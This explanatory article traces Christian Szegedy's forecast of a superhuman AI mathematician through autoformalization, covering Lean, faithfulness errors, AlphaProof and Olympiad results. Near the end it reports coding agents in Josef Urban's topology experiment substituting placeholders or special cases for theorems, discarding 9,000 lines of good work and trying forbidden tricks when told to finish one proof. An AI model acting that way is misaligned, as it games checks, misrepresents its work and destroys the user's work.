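# Christian Szegedy's prediction of a superhuman AI mathematician through autoformalization

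## What Szegedy predicted, and when

In 2019 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would be better than people at mathematics within ten years. He later brought the date forward to 2026, and he has a bet on it with the AI researcher François Chollet. He expected machines to get there through autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary written mathematics into a form that a computer can check step by step. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast can now be compared with what AI systems have done. The comparison takes some care, because Szegedy has described the target in several different ways, and some of the best-known versions are other people's summaries.

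Szegedy has a doctorate in discrete mathematics but made his name in computer vision. In the podcast episode *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (The Information Bottleneck, 2026), the hosts introduce him as co-inventor of Inception, a neural network for recognizing images, and of batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network on a steady scale while it trains. After Google he was a founding scientist at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he left to work on formal mathematics. In 2026 he is at Math Inc, whose program Gauss does autoformalization. This change of role affects how to read his predictions, because he was a researcher arguing for a line of research in 2019 and is now predicting the success of something his own company builds.

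### Formal proofs and autoformalization

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose. These informal proofs leave out whatever the author expects a trained reader to fill in, and other mathematicians check them by reading them. For example, an informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one line: the numbers are 2a and 2b, and 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A formal proof has to state that a and b are whole numbers, define "even", and cite the rule that allows the 2 to move outside the bracket. The author writes all this in a precise language so that a program can check every step.

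Proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, are software for writing and checking formal proofs. The user usually writes a script of high-level commands, or "tactics", which the software expands into long chains of elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step. Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, points out that as long as the kernel stays the same, people can add arbitrarily complicated machinery to the rest of the system without endangering the correctness of the proofs. That machinery can include an AI system, even one that makes many bad guesses, because the kernel rejects them.

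Formalization means rewriting a statement or a proof from prose into this formal language, which is slow work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took more than 20 person-years by Szegedy's figure. He thought it highly unlikely that people would formalize a significant portion of mathematics in the coming decades without extensive automation. In autoformalization, an AI system does the translating. Szegedy reserved the term for systems that could automatically handle "significant portions of mathematics from a natural language input" and automatically verify the result.

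Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formalization is faithful, that is, whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one it came from. If the translator writes "positive" where the original had "not negative", Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

### The forecast of 2019

The earliest record of the prediction is a chat message from April 2019 by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. He was describing a recent conference on AI and theorem proving to other Lean users in *AITP*, a thread that Johan Commelin had started in 2018. Buzzard wrote that someone from Google had told him "computers would be better than humans at maths within 10 years", and later that evening he named the person as Szegedy. The wording is Buzzard's, but he heard the prediction directly from Szegedy and had no obvious reason to overstate it.

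The argument Buzzard passed on was an analogy with computer vision. Twenty years earlier, "everyone said it was completely impossible" to solve, and it had since led to self-driving cars. Szegedy used to work in computer vision, so he had seen the experts' pessimism proved wrong at first hand. The analogy shows that such pessimism can be badly wrong, but it gives no particular reason to expect that experts will be proved wrong about mathematics, or that it will happen in ten years.

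Buzzard added that "not everyone believed this" at the meeting. The people who answered him online were doubtful too, though more puzzled than dismissive. Reid Barton had heard similar claims from AI researchers and could not decide whether to give more weight to their greater knowledge of AI or his greater knowledge of mathematics. Buzzard felt the same. Jeremy Avigad, a logician, thought that progress so far looked limited and that mathematics was unlike the fields where machine learning had succeeded, but he wondered whether he was missing something. He added that Szegedy had co-written several highly cited papers, one of them with more than 12,000 citations after four years.

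Buzzard had a more specific complaint about the research he had seen. Speakers would train a program on 70% of a collection of theorems and announce that it could prove 56% of the rest (the numbers are his illustration). When he asked which ones, and whether any of them were hard, he got no useful answer. A program could get a score like that by proving only two-line corollaries of theorems it was trained on. Chris Hughes, another member of the forum, proposed a smaller goal. He suggested that even a program that never proved the Riemann hypothesis might learn to fill in the easy parts of proofs, and so make formal proof practical for research mathematicians. Buzzard called that "a far more realistic goal".

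Szegedy's own text followed in July 2019, in the draft of a paper he published the next year. It is the only long first-hand source for the prediction, and it leaves unclear exactly what he predicted. In the introduction he wrote that machines would "surpass humans in general reasoning" in the next decade, and that the best chance of this was "creating a super-human mathematician first via autoformalization". If the superhuman mathematician has to come before superhuman general reasoning, and the latter arrives within the decade, then the mathematician must also arrive within the decade.

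The conclusion of the same draft makes a more modest prediction than the introduction. Szegedy wrote that autoformalization "enables" a "human level mathematical reasoning engine" within the next ten years. The next sentence says this engine "could lead" to artificial mathematicians of "human or super-human" ability, but gives no date. Elsewhere in the draft, he asked whether an AI agent would ever reason as well as the best humans in the world in most established domains of mathematics. This third standard is well above the level of an ordinary professional but still short of superhuman.

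Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, an essay from about 2021 in a newsletter on mathematics and AI, quotes the sentence from the conclusion with "could enable" instead of "enables". The softer verb probably comes from the published version of the paper. It makes the forecast closer to a statement of possibility, which is much harder to get wrong. The mathematician who wrote the essay still held Szegedy to a demanding standard. He asked which humans "human level" referred to, and decided that Szegedy could hardly mean anything less than equalling and then defeating winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He noted that nearly all human mathematicians fall short of human level by that standard.

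"The next decade", counted from July 2019, runs to the middle of 2029. The original forecast therefore has more than two years left, although the revised date is about to pass.

### The move to 2026

Siobhan Roberts reported in the *New York Times* in 2023 that Szegedy had predicted in 2019 that a computer system would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems within a decade, and that in 2022 he had changed the date to 2026. This is a journalist's summary, and it is the first explicit statement on record of the standard of matching or exceeding the best mathematicians. The revision cut the time remaining in 2022 from about seven years to about four.

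By September 2025 Szegedy was chief scientist at Morph Labs, an AI startup, and was talking about more than mathematics. According to the summary of TWIML AI's podcast interview *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he contrasts the error-prone informal reasoning of language models with formal reasoning that a program can verify. Autoformalization would supply reliable data for training models "capable of surpassing human scientists in specialized domains". The summary also mentions his predictions for reaching superintelligence but gives no year, so it doesn't help establish the date he had in mind. He still expected the ability to come from formal mathematics, six years after the draft.

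Szegedy's riskiest prediction appeared in 2026 in a *Science News* feature, published online as *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. It seems to be the same piece as Ornes (2026), *The Great Disruption*, in the print edition. According to a copy of the passage posted by a forum user, nymnympseudonym, Szegedy predicts that AI systems will reach "superhuman intelligence" in mathematics "this year". The article explains the phrase as the ability to solve problems that humans can't, and adds, "So far, that hasn't happened." Only the words "superhuman intelligence" are in quotation marks there, so the explanation may be the journalist's, but it is still the closest thing in the record to a test that an outsider could apply.

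In the same article, Szegedy predicts that AI models will next become better than humans at formalizing proofs, and soon afterwards create proofs from scratch. Then, he says, "the game is over." He expects mathematicians to still have a job, pointing the AI systems towards "the areas that we actually care about", while the problem-solving part of the subject will "basically vanish". His view of their role has hardly changed since 2019, when he wrote that mathematicians would shift from solving puzzles to posing interesting questions and giving the system high-level direction.

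Buzzard is also in the article, as a sceptic. He warns that AI-written Lean code may pass the checker and still fail to represent the theorem the mathematician had in mind, and he had not yet seen any advance in AI that would help in his own work. He sounded more impressed a few months later, in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) asked him about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained it with Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be run backwards if a certain quantity, the Jacobian determinant, has the same non-zero value everywhere. In Alpöge's example the determinant is −2 at every point, but three different starting points land in the same place, so the map cannot be run backwards.

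Buzzard called the result "very exciting" and, in Fortune's paraphrase, a sign that language models could eventually reach the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had warned about half a decade earlier. The prediction was in fact seven years old, and Szegedy had been promoting the prospect rather than warning about it. The word "eventually" suggests that Buzzard, who first wrote the prediction down, did not think it had come true yet, with five months of 2026 left.

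### The bet with Chollet

Chollet, known for the ARC puzzles, which test whether an AI system can solve problems unlike any it has seen, was a colleague of Szegedy's at Google. The 2019 draft thanks him as one of Szegedy's close collaborators. The main public record of their bet is the podcast episode of 4 May 2026, on which Szegedy was the guest. In their notes, the hosts describe it as a bet that "AI will hit superhuman mathematician level by 2026". He and the hosts discussed the bet for about two and a half minutes, starting about 52 minutes into the episode.

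The terms of the bet do not appear to be public. There is no record of a stake, odds, a judge, a criterion for winning or an exact deadline. "By 2026" could mean before the year began or before it ends. The hosts were still using the future tense in May, which fits a deadline of 31 December but does not confirm it. The bet is good evidence that Szegedy was willing to commit himself to the date in front of an informed colleague, but it offers no independent standard for whether he was right. Even if a machine proved a famous conjecture in the last week of December, the two men could disagree about who had won.

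### Two claims in one prediction

The dated statements differ in the level they name, in the deadline, and in whose words have come down.

| Date | Level | Deadline | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | "better than humans" at mathematics | within 10 years | Buzzard, reporting a conversation |
| July 2019, introduction | "super-human mathematician" | the next decade (implied) | Szegedy |
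| July 2019, conclusion | "human level" reasoning engine | the next decade | Szegedy |
| 2022, reported in 2023 | match or exceed the best mathematicians | 2026 | Roberts |
| September 2025 | "surpassing human scientists" in specialized domains | none given | TWIML AI |
| 2026 | "superhuman intelligence" in mathematics | the end of 2026 | *Science News*, partly quoting Szegedy |
| May 2026 | "superhuman mathematician level" | "by 2026" | The Information Bottleneck |

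The 2019 draft used both "human level" and, in its introduction, "super-human". Szegedy has since dropped the weaker version. In all his statements about 2026 he predicts a system at least as good as the best human mathematicians, and in the latest he predicts a better one, in less time than he first allowed. A system as good as a competent professor would arguably have satisfied the conclusion of the 2019 draft, but it would not win the bet.

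All of these predictions are forms of what can be called the level claim, which is about how good AI will be at mathematics and by when. The separate route claim is that autoformalization will get AI there, and Szegedy has made it with varying force. In the 2019 introduction autoformalization is "our best chance", and in the abstract it "might be still the most promising path". He also allowed that one might train a mathematical reasoning system without it, if someone could define precisely what makes a mathematical statement interesting. Read strictly, those phrases rank autoformalization above the other paths without ruling them out. The 2026 version is firmer because it sets out a sequence in which machines overtake people at formalizing, then they produce new proofs, and then the game is over.

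Either claim could turn out true without the other. If a language model that had learned mathematics mostly from prose found a prose proof of a great open problem, and people then translated it into Lean to check it, that would be evidence for the level claim but very little evidence for the route claim. Alternatively, AI systems might formalize every textbook and never discover anything. Autoformalization would then have worked as a technology, much as Hughes hoped in 2019, without producing a superhuman mathematician.

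The May 2026 episode suggests a clearer way to tell the two apart. According to the hosts' list of topics, the conversation turned right after the bet to what was still missing: better verification and a much larger store of formalized mathematics. An earlier topic was enlarging Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of formalized mathematics, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If AI reaches the level Szegedy predicted while that library is still a small fraction of the size he wants, he will have been at least partly wrong about what AI needed to get there.

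## Why autoformalization was expected to produce a superhuman mathematician

Szegedy's argument that a machine translating existing mathematics would become better at mathematics than the people who wrote it began with games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better than any human at go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Szegedy took this as evidence that a neural network combined with search could learn to reason, but in the 2019 draft he explained why the same method would not carry over to mathematics.

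A mathematics program working on its own has to choose what to prove, whereas a go program always has an opponent of its own strength and every game has a winner. Most true statements are uninteresting, and Szegedy knew of no way to steer a search towards the interesting ones. Failed proofs also give poor feedback, because it is hard to tell how close an attempt came to succeeding. And if the program invented its own definitions, the result would be "alien mathematics" that people could hardly read, let alone evaluate.

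So he took the program's goals from human mathematics instead. Books and papers contain an enormous number of statements that somebody thought worth proving. Nearly all of them are in prose, which a proof assistant can't process, so the program needs a translator. In the conference slides *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy (2020) gave the reason for working from prose: "this is where the data is".

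### The proposed system

Szegedy published a shorter version of the draft in July 2020, but the draft has the fuller description of the system.

Szegedy proposed that the translator should approximate the formal statement instead of trying to produce it exactly. He called the more obvious design naive. In that design, a translator turns each sentence into a formal statement and a prover tries to prove it. But a sentence in a paper may depend on an assumption from many pages earlier, or on a definition in a cited textbook, and one mistake ruins the translation.

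The system starts with a picture of the page, because formulas and diagrams carry much of the content. A vision model converts the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like coordinates on a map. A second model gives coordinates to formal statements, so that statements with similar meanings lie close together. Training is meant to bring the page's coordinates close to those of the correct formal statement. The vision model therefore predicts the statement's coordinates without writing the statement out.

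A search then looks for an actual statement near that spot. It starts from theorems that already have formal proofs and applies rules of inference to them, so everything it produces is also a theorem with a proof. A third model, the part of the system that learns to prove things, suggests which rule to apply next and which known theorems to combine. It earns a reward for getting close to the target. If the search ends up somewhere else, the system can also learn from the route by treating the place it reached as the goal. Szegedy expected a practical version to search backwards from the goal as well, as most provers did.

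When the search finds a nontrivial statement close enough to a page's coordinates, the system treats it as the page's translation and adds the pair to the translator's training data. A better translator gives the search better targets, and a better prover reaches more of them and fills larger gaps in the informal arguments. Szegedy hoped that this loop would improve indefinitely.

Without the engineering details, the argument needs four things to be true:

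1. Written mathematics is plentiful and formal mathematics is scarce.
2. A model can learn to translate between them from very few matched examples.
3. Checked proofs give a training signal that cannot be argued with.
4. The loop does not stall below the level of the best humans.

Formal mathematics is scarce. The largest libraries Szegedy listed in 2019 held some tens of thousands of theorems each. Mathematics written in prose is far more abundant, but that alone is not a reason to formalize it, since a model can also learn from prose directly. The case for formal proofs depends on the fact that a computer can check them. Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, gives a simple version of this argument in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 1,000-step argument without error about 0.004% of the time, assuming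 that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to correct one. He adds that, whatever the exact error rate, if an AI system wrote 100 papers a day and one of them was wrong, he would still have to read all 100 to find it. That is a good reason to want formal proofs, though it doesn't show that a system needs them to become good at mathematics.

### Learning to translate from a few examples

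The plan for training the translator was the vaguest part of the draft. The translator might start from a dictionary of fewer than a thousand definitions, or from a few hundred matched statements in the book on the Kepler conjecture. It might also learn by translating statements between natural and formal language and back, with a penalty when the result differed from the original. Szegedy admitted that it was "highly uncertain" how good the starting translations had to be before this loop could sustain itself.

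Three years later he co-authored a paper with a much simpler method. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used general-purpose language models to do the translating, mainly Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. The researchers gave Codex about ten worked examples and a competition problem in English, then asked it to state the problem in Isabelle. Nobody had trained Codex for this task, and Isabelle's main public archive of proofs made up at most 0.18% of Codex's training data. The researchers checked 150 randomly chosen problems by hand and found 38 perfect translations, or 25.3%. The most common fault was a failure to match an ordinary phrase to its formal counterpart, such as "the greatest possible value" to Isabelle's function for a maximum.

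They then used the translations to train a prover. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were grammatical Isabelle. The prover found proofs for 782 of these. After training on those proofs, it could prove 1,011, and the researchers trained it again on the larger set. It then solved 35.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems. The paper highlights the comparison with the best earlier system, which scored 29.6%. The researchers' own prover had scored 29.9% before the extra training, so autoformalization added 5.3 percentage points, 4.1 in the first round and 1.2 in the second.

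If the 25.3% rate of correct translation held for the full set, most of the statements the prover trained on were mistranslated, yet it still improved. A mistranslated theorem can still be useful practice in proving things.

The result also contradicted the 2019 draft, in which Szegedy had concluded that direct translation would be "brittle, hard to engineer and unlikely to work". Codex translated directly from text, without pictures or a map of meanings. Szegedy was wrong about the design, but this helped his larger argument, because direct translation turned out to be easier than he had thought.

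In the same year, Szegedy moved his date to 2026. The paper's results plausibly influenced that change, though this is an inference. In 2019 he had called the translator the weakest point of the plan, and now any large language model could do rudimentary translation. Translation also improved with model size. When Wu and colleagues gave a school word problem to three versions of Google's PaLM model, only the largest translated it correctly, and AI companies were going to build larger models anyway. The loop had also been run twice and had helped both times. The paper ends with the hope that better versions could reach human level at both formalization and reasoning.

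Results on school competition problems were weak evidence for such a large hope. The researchers had chosen these problems partly because Isabelle's libraries already contained most of the necessary definitions. When translating the standard topology theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact, Codex confused different kinds of product. The study also covered only problem statements, and the researchers wrote that translating whole theories along with their definitions would "require new research ideas".

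### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The third premise is true of proofs, but training an autoformalization system also requires checking whether its translations are faithful, which Lean's kernel cannot do.

Take the statement "there are infinitely many primes". A faithful formalization says that for every number n there is a number p such that p is prime and p is greater than n:

∀n ∃p (p is prime ∧ p > n)

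Mathlib's version, which *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) reproduces, has "at least n" instead of "greater than n". The two versions are equivalent because the statement covers every n. Mathlib's proof takes the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 and shows that this factor cannot be smaller than n.

Now suppose the translator writes "if … then" where it should have written "and":

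∀n ∃p (p is prime → p > n)

This means that for every n there is a p such that, if p is prime, then p is greater than n. Choosing p = 0 proves it, because 0 is not prime, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean's natural numbers include 0, as *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns translators, so this choice is allowed, although 4 would work just as well. Lean correctly accepts the proof. But the theorem would still be true if there were only three primes, because it doesn't depend on how many there are.

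This is worse than an ordinary mistake for a system that learns from successful proofs, because the faulty version is far easier to prove than the real one. The system keeps whatever it can prove, so it will tend to keep the faulty version.

Errors of this kind occur in practice. *FormalRx* (2026) records a translator making the opposite swap in a problem about n different positive integers. The translation should have said that if two positions in the list differ, the numbers there differ. Instead it said that any two positions differ and so do their numbers. Since "any two positions" includes a position paired with itself, no list can satisfy this, and a theorem about lists that can't exist is automatically true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum. The formal statement should say that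 there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the order is reversed, the statement says only that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y, which can be proved by letting x be y. In that paper's pilot study, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

In 2019, Szegedy had already named this danger as one of four ways the project could fail. The translator might train on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse. He suggested some filters. The system could try to prove a candidate translation without the earlier results that the text relies on, and flag it if the proof was easy. It could also translate the candidate back into prose and compare it with the original. The first filter would catch the faulty statement about primes, but it would also reject statements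 that really are easy to prove. He called filtering one of the "most critical and weakest" points of the proposal.

### How often translations go wrong

Recent measurements suggest that faithfulness is still a weak point. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compared how many of a system's translations Lean accepted as well-formed with how many were also faithful to the original meaning. The paper's own agent, which could consult Lean as it worked, produced well-formed statements for 87.2% of problems, but its statements passed the faithfulness test for only 57.7%. That 29.5-point gap was the widest of any system in the comparison, and the narrowest was 1.3 points. Most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements came from Lean's feedback, but nearly half of that gain failed the faithfulness test.

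Two language models judged the translations in that study, and both had to give a translation at least nine out of ten for it to pass. An earlier re-examination of miniF2F, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), gives reason to be careful with such judges. It had people check translations by Herald, which was allowed up to 128 attempts at each problem. Herald's automated judge had marked about 97% of them correct, but the human reviewers accepted about 66%. For a second translator, Kimina, the judge accepted about 98% and the reviewers around 90%, so the size of the inflation depends a lot on the system.

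Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole process, from reading a problem in English to proving the right theorem. It succeeded on about 36% of problems, although published accuracies of 97% for translation and 69% for proof suggested that about two in three would succeed. Flaws in the benchmark explained part of the gap. In more than half of the problems, the formal and informal versions did not match, often because the formal one was easier, and 16 formal statements were impossible to prove. Provers had been getting credit for solving the easier versions, and they failed more often on faithful translations. After the researchers corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements, the best combination of translator and prover reached 70%.

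None of this directly undermines the 2022 result, because Wu and colleagues checked their 25.3% figure by hand and used the Isabelle version of miniF2F, while the re-examination covered the Lean version.

### Szegedy's reply

When Kontorovich raised the problem of mistranslation, Szegedy replied, "It doesn't matter if the formalized statements and definitions are wrong!" Kontorovich was shocked but came to think the point was profound. Mathematicians have often got definitions and conjectures, including the Poincaré conjecture, slightly wrong at first and corrected them later. Szegedy expects the same of a formal library. People or machines will try to build on a faulty statement, find that it doesn't do what it should, and fix it. If nobody ever builds on it, it does no harm.

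Kontorovich gives an example of how this could work. Suppose a library says that for every positive ε there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε. This looks right, but Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0 (every function in Lean must have a value for every input), so N = 0 proves it. Someone who later tries to use the statement to show that 1/n tends to 0 will get stuck, because N = 0 doesn't help, and will discover that the statement should have required N to be positive.

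An automated prover can find some translation errors faster. When Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover, it searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation at the same time. It disproved "embarrassingly many" of the statements he had written, and he could usually see which assumption he had forgotten. This method only catches translations that are false, so it would miss the faulty statement on primes, which is true.

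The question came up again on the Lean forum in January 2026. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Discussion*, had argued that autoformalization has no built-in verification. Kontorovich replied with Szegedy's view that the verification is the "long-term stability and success of the theory", meaning that the theory should prove everything mathematicians want to be true and nothing more. Huschenbeth agreed that this makes mathematics as a whole robust, but still thought mathematicians would need to check the statements.

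The reply is convincing for a large library in constant use over many years, but less so for a training loop, which may learn from a bad translation long before anyone tries to build on it. It also offers little help with a result that matters for its own sake, such as a proof of a famous conjecture. Kontorovich's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it a value there. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the usual statement of the hypothesis would have been false in Lean, and an AI system could have announced a disproof. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the function, worked out that the value is not 0, but the need for such checks is one reason Kontorovich says he can't endorse Szegedy's position.

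Definitions are a particular difficulty because a bad one can go unnoticed through several layers of a theory, and correcting it then means reworking everything built on it. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) cites a case study by Ilin and Nugent in which only 1 of 62 definitions was both correct and reusable. The paper proposes proving a few basic properties of each new definition immediately and revising the definition if the results aren't as expected. This resembles Szegedy's idea of correction through use, but the check happens before other work depends on the definition.

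### From translation to discovery

The fourth premise is needed to get from a useful tool to a superhuman mathematician, and it has the least support. Szegedy wrote that human or superhuman problem solving would emerge "very soon after" a successful autoformalization system. The obvious objection is that such a system works from proofs people have already found. Kontorovich, who very much wants autoformalization, calls it a much more modest goal than proving new theorems.

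Szegedy defends the prediction by arguing that formalizing a proof already involves proving things, since informal proofs leave so much out. A well-known textbook takes a few lines to show that the square root of 2 is irrational, while Kontorovich's formal version of the same argument took 140. Shafto, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, gives an example in the talk *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* of one theorem that needed 39 definitions and lemmas, although the whole paper had contained only 19. A system that can fill such gaps has learned to solve many small problems. If it keeps learning to fill larger ones, it could eventually prove an open conjecture, where the missing part is the entire proof. Mathematicians have also written down many open conjectures in prose, which a translator could formalize as targets for the prover.

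But filling a gap in a published proof is different from solving an open problem. An expert has already judged the missing step to be true and routine, and the surrounding text shows where it starts and ends. An open problem comes with no such assurance, and solving it may require definitions that don't exist yet. Getting better at filling gaps may lead smoothly to solving open problems, but the argument doesn't prove that it must.

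The evidence at the time was thin. According to the slides from Szegedy's 2020 talk, his group's prover, DeepHOL, proved 50% of a library of existing theorems after learning from human proofs, 56% without human proofs, and 60% with both kinds of training. Buzzard had complained about percentages like these, and the 2019 draft acknowledges that most of the proofs machines found were fairly short. In 2022, a second round of training produced a smaller gain than the first, but two rounds couldn't show where the loop would level off. AlphaProof and Math Inc's Gauss later provided stronger tests.

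### The limits of Mathlib

Even a perfect translator needs formal definitions of the things it translates. Mathlib had roughly 2 million lines of code in September 2025, when Kontorovich wrote that he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him. He thought the library would have to grow to 10 million lines, then 100 million and beyond. It also seemed to him, though he gave no measurements, that new mathematics was growing at a faster exponential rate than the formal libraries, which would never catch up if that continued.

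Szegedy sees this as the reason to build autoformalization, since machines can write the library much faster than people. Libraries can grow quickly. As recently as 2019, Szegedy recommended other proof assistants over Lean, partly because Lean had no significant library yet. The plan is still somewhat circular, because a system translating a research paper has to supply any definitions Mathlib lacks, and the case study found only 1 success in 62 for definitions.

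Kontorovich also hoped that AI would close the gap, but more slowly. He thought that with sustained help from AI, Mathlib could reach the necessary scale in many core areas of mathematics within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035).

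## Whether formalization turned out to be the route

The first serious test of Szegedy's plan came in July 2024, at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind tried the problems with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, a program for geometry. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which was silver-medal level and one point short of gold.

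The programs had much more time than the students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours. The programs finished one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

### How AlphaProof learned

In 2019 Szegedy objected to copying AlphaZero on the grounds that a mathematics program has to choose what to prove. AlphaProof copies AlphaZero but avoids this problem as he suggested, by taking its goals from problems that people have written down. DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate about a million problems from prose into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the team's later *Nature* paper, reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, about 80 for each original problem.

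The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, gets a score and adjusts. Chen and Jiang (2026) explain in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* how this works with Lean. At each point Lean displays what the program may assume and what it still has to prove. Suppose the goal is to show that every natural number is even or odd. The program enters a tactic that introduces an arbitrary number n, and Lean displays the new goal of showing that this particular n is even or odd. The program loses a point for every step, so short proofs score better than long ones. If a step splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts.

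A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both to decide which lines to explore. When a goal splits into parts, the search starts with the one that looks hardest. When Lean accepts a finished proof, the network trains on it. The system favours practice problems that it has never solved or solves only some of the time. During the contest, DeepMind ran the same loop on the Olympiad problems. The system generated variations of a problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those until it could prove the original.

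Mistranslated problems were still useful for training AlphaProof, as they had been for the prover that Wu and colleagues trained in 2022. AlphaProof could learn even from false problems because it trained on disproofs as well as proofs. In the contest, where a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Of the systems that have done well at mathematics, AlphaProof is the closest to what Szegedy proposed. Like Szegedy, DeepMind justifies the design by the shortage of formal data and the reliability of checked proofs. But Szegedy wanted a machine that could read whole books and papers, including their definitions, and AlphaProof used Gemini to translate only problem statements. He also expected the translator to improve along with the prover, whereas in DeepMind's account only the prover improves.

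Some of the work also happened outside Lean. Several Olympiad problems require an answer as well as a proof (for example, "find all pairs"), and AlphaProof needed a candidate answer before it had a definite statement to prove. The public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidates and found the right answer every time, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread Wieser opened in 2025.

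Szegedy doesn't appear to have helped develop AlphaProof, although at least one article says he did. DeepMind's acknowledgements list the project's leaders, past and present contributors, and advisers, and he isn't among them.

### Gold medals with and without Lean

In 2025 DeepMind attempted the contest without Lean and got a better score. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report 35 points out of 42, with perfect solutions to five problems. The model took the official problem descriptions as input and wrote its proofs in prose within the students' time limit, and IMO coordinators graded them. OpenAI got the same score with an experimental general-purpose model, also writing in prose. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, not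 the IMO.

Harmonic, a startup, solved the same number of problems with a system called Aristotle. A problem counts as solved only when Aristotle has a complete Lean proof or, for geometry, a proof that another program has checked. All three systems failed on the sixth problem.

Harmonic's Aristotle relies on prose too. According to the paper *Aristotle* (2025), a language model first writes an informal proof, breaks it into short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. A search program then tries to prove each lemma. If the main theorem is still unproved, the model gets a list of the lemmas that were proved and writes new ones to replace the rest. People translated the contest problems by hand, as they had for AlphaProof, but the model autoformalized all the lemmas. Harmonic also used autoformalization in training, because its collection of problems was too large for people to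 translate.

Lean helped correct the reasoning here as well as check the final result. One draft for Problem 4 confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. Aristotle's attempt to formalize the argument exposed the error, and Aristotle then filled the gap while keeping the main idea.

Still, two systems that wrote only prose did as well as one whose proofs had to pass Lean's checks, so formal checking was not necessary for a gold medal. DeepMind's switch to prose did not necessarily cause its improvement from 28 points to 35. The company had another year to improve Gemini, and it had already tested a prose system on the 2024 problems, with results it called very promising. In November 2025, Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, a member of the Lean forum, asked whether DeepMind had tried AlphaProof on that year's contest and found it inadequate, but no one had answered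 in the thread three months later.

Lean systems have also kept up in contests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for university students. But formal checking is easier to do without in a contest, because the proofs are fairly short and expert graders are available. Harmonic's argument for Lean is about harder material, where checking a complicated prose proof may be almost as difficult for a person as writing one.

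### Autoformalization as a tool

Autoformalization itself has advanced much faster than most specialists expected, whatever part it played in making AI good at mathematics. Josef Urban, who has worked on it since 2014 and thinks he probably coined the term, estimated that year that it was 25 years away from being usable. In 2022, Codex still had trouble stating a standard theorem of topology. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban 2026) describes an experiment Urban ran about 12 years after his estimate, in which he asked general-purpose coding agents to formalize a 241-page topology textbook. They wrote about 130,000 lines between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, for roughly $100 in subscription fees. The results include complete proofs of several major theorems, one of them more than 10,000 lines long.

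An agent, usually running ChatGPT 5.2, wrote formal proofs, and a proof checker accepted or rejected them. Whenever the agent stopped, a script sent it the same short instruction to continue, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 times in all. Urban used Megalodon, a proof assistant so obscure that the models can have seen very little of it in training.

He also had to guard against the agents' bad habits. They sometimes wrote a placeholder or a special case where the book had a general theorem, so faithfulness was a problem here too. They once discarded 9,000 lines of good work. When he told an agent to finish one particular proof and do nothing else, it tried tricks that his rules normally forbade.

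Gauss, the specialized system at Szegedy's company Math Inc, completed a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which gives a sharp bound on the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. People had worked on that project for about 18 months, and Gauss finished it in two or three weeks (accounts differ). Gauss started from what those people had already built, so comparing the two periods directly would overstate its speed.

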